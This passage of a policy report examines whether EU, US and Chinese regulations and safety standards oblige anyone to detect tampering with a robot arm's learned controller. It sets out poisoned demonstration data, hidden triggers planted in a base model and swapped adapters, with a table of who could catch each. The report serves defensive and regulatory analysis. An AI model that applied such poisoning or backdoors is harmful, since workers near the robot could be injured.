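The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation from 2024, covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, so it covers most new robots. Manufacturers must protect stored data, programs and settings against unauthorised changes, provide security updates, and keep a software bill of materials. The act set 11 September 2026 as the start date for reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities, and 11 December 2027 for most other duties.

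The law defines software as computer code, so lawyers could argue about whether a file of weights is software. The answer matters little for an adapter already on the robot, because the duty to protect data covers the adapter either way. It may matter more for the bill of materials, since an integrator could list the program that loads the model and leave out the model.

Manufacturers must also exercise due diligence when they build in components from other firms. This is the closest the act comes to requiring them to examine the base model. The model's publisher may have no matching duty, because the act largely exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. The integrator would then be responsible for the model without any obligation to it from the publisher.

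### Rules in the United States and China

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, has no standard specific to industrial robots, and a packing arm can be sold without prior approval. R15.06, the national version of ISO 10218, is voluntary unless a contract or local rule requires it.

Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, such as falling boxes. It would be harder to show that a backdoor in an adapter is a recognised hazard, because there seems to be no public record of one in a deployed robot. After the first accident caused by such a backdoor, other employers could no longer use that defence.

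China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to use training data from lawful sources and to improve the quality of that data. The rules apply to services offered to the public, so they do not cover a robot model used only inside a warehouse. Even a provider they do cover could obtain poisoned recordings from a lawful source.

### A tampered adapter under these rules

Suppose the integrator delivers the packing arm to an EU warehouse in March 2027. The Machinery Regulation applies, but the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act and the new AI requirements for machinery do not. The arm has no gripper interlock, so the integrator has classed the weights as critical data.

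| Tampering | Who could catch it | Is anyone obliged to look? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor poisons the demonstrations | The integrator, by reviewing recordings and testing the arm | **No** specific duty to examine training data |
| The publisher plants a trigger in the base model | The integrator, by testing and scanning the model | **No** specific duty until the Cyber Resilience Act's rule on components applies |
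| An intruder swaps the adapter on the integrator's file server | The integrator, by comparing hashes before installation | Unclear, because the machine isn't finished and the draft of EN 50742 excludes external systems |
| An intruder swaps the adapter on the installed arm | The robot's start-up check | Yes, the integrator must protect critical data |
| An intruder raises the speed limit in the safety controller | The safety controller's integrity check | Yes, and the certification body may also have tested this check |

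In the first two cases, the integrator must still reduce the risk of falling boxes, and a good engineer might find the tampering while doing so. But the integrator's duty is to make the arm safe, and a month of successful tests would look like evidence that the arm is safe.

No outside body has to examine the adapter in any of the five cases. Because the controller performs no safety function, the integrator can do its own assessment of the installation and sign its own declaration. National authorities can inspect the arm later, usually after a complaint or an accident. The warehouse owner has duties as an employer but probably has neither the training data nor the skills to check the adapter.

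Updates are just as lightly supervised. According to a summary of the Machinery Regulation by iTeh, which sells standards, a substantial digital modification that affects safety requires a new conformity assessment. The regulation counts a modification as substantial only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it. An integrator that plans monthly adapters from the start can therefore release them without a new assessment each time. A malicious swap would be unplanned, but an attacker would not request an assessment.

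The buyer can fill some of these gaps by contract. A warehouse owner could require a signed list of the base model, demonstrations and adapter, and ask for the results of an independent scan. These terms would create a duty to check for tampering, but they wouldn't make the scanner any better at finding a trigger.

### Whether safety standards should cover security

One argument for keeping security out of safety standards is that the standards change too slowly to keep up with attacks. The third edition of IEC 61508 will arrive more than 16 years after the second, and a list of attacks from 2010 would have been useless for most of that period. IEC 62443 already covers industrial security, and if two standards set overlapping rules, manufacturers have to satisfy both and sort out any conflicts. Safety assessors may also be poor judges of cryptography. If a certificate covered resistance to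 attack, someone would have to review it whenever a new attack appeared, and IBF Solutions notes that machines often last 20 years or more.

Safety targets are also difficult to apply to tampering, because they are failure rates and an attacker has no failure rate. The draft of EN 50742 shows that protection requirements can still be set. It bases them on how easily an attack could succeed and how badly it could hurt someone, and leaves out the chance of being targeted.

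Supporters of including security can point to IEC 61511, a safety standard derived from IEC 61508 that covers process plants such as refineries. It requires engineers to carry out a security risk assessment describing the devices, the threats, the possible consequences and the measures taken. The safety system must also be resilient against the risks they identify. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* still finds these requirements too weak, noting for example that the standard requires access control without advising who should have access.

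The mathematician and safety specialist Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, complained that the draft left out cybersecurity almost completely. Ladkin had cut back on committee work because of how the committees handled the issue, and blames large companies for trying to avoid responsibility and liability. This is one participant's account, and a company could oppose a security clause for honest reasons, but it suggests that the omission wasn't purely a technical judgement.

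Ladkin also rejects the view that little can be done. By this account, about 90% of published vulnerabilities in industrial control products come from poor input checking, which modern programming tools can prevent at a manageable cost. This is a good argument for including ordinary software security. It doesn't extend to backdoors, because a tampered adapter is a valid input with the right format and number of weights.

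Security measures can affect safety, which is another reason to consider the two together. The draft of EN 50742 warns that cryptography can slow a safety function's response. If checking signatures on messages added 0.05 seconds to the packing arm's reaction time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s and an arm moving at 1.0 m/s would together cover another 0.13 m. The protective distance would have to grow from 1.09 m to 1.22 m, but a security team working alone might not know that the arm has a protective distance.

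It would probably be better to put a short binding clause in the safety standard and leave the methods to IEC 62443. The clause could require the safety assessor to see a current security analysis and check that it covers every component the safety argument relies on. This requirement wouldn't go out of date quickly, and the assessor wouldn't need to be an expert on attacks.

For learned controllers, the clause would need one more requirement, because there is not yet a reliable test for hidden triggers that a committee could prescribe. The clause could require the integrator to list each hazard for which the safety case relies on the weights being untampered. For the packing arm without an interlock, the list would include the falling box, and the assessor could ask why the arm has no interlock.
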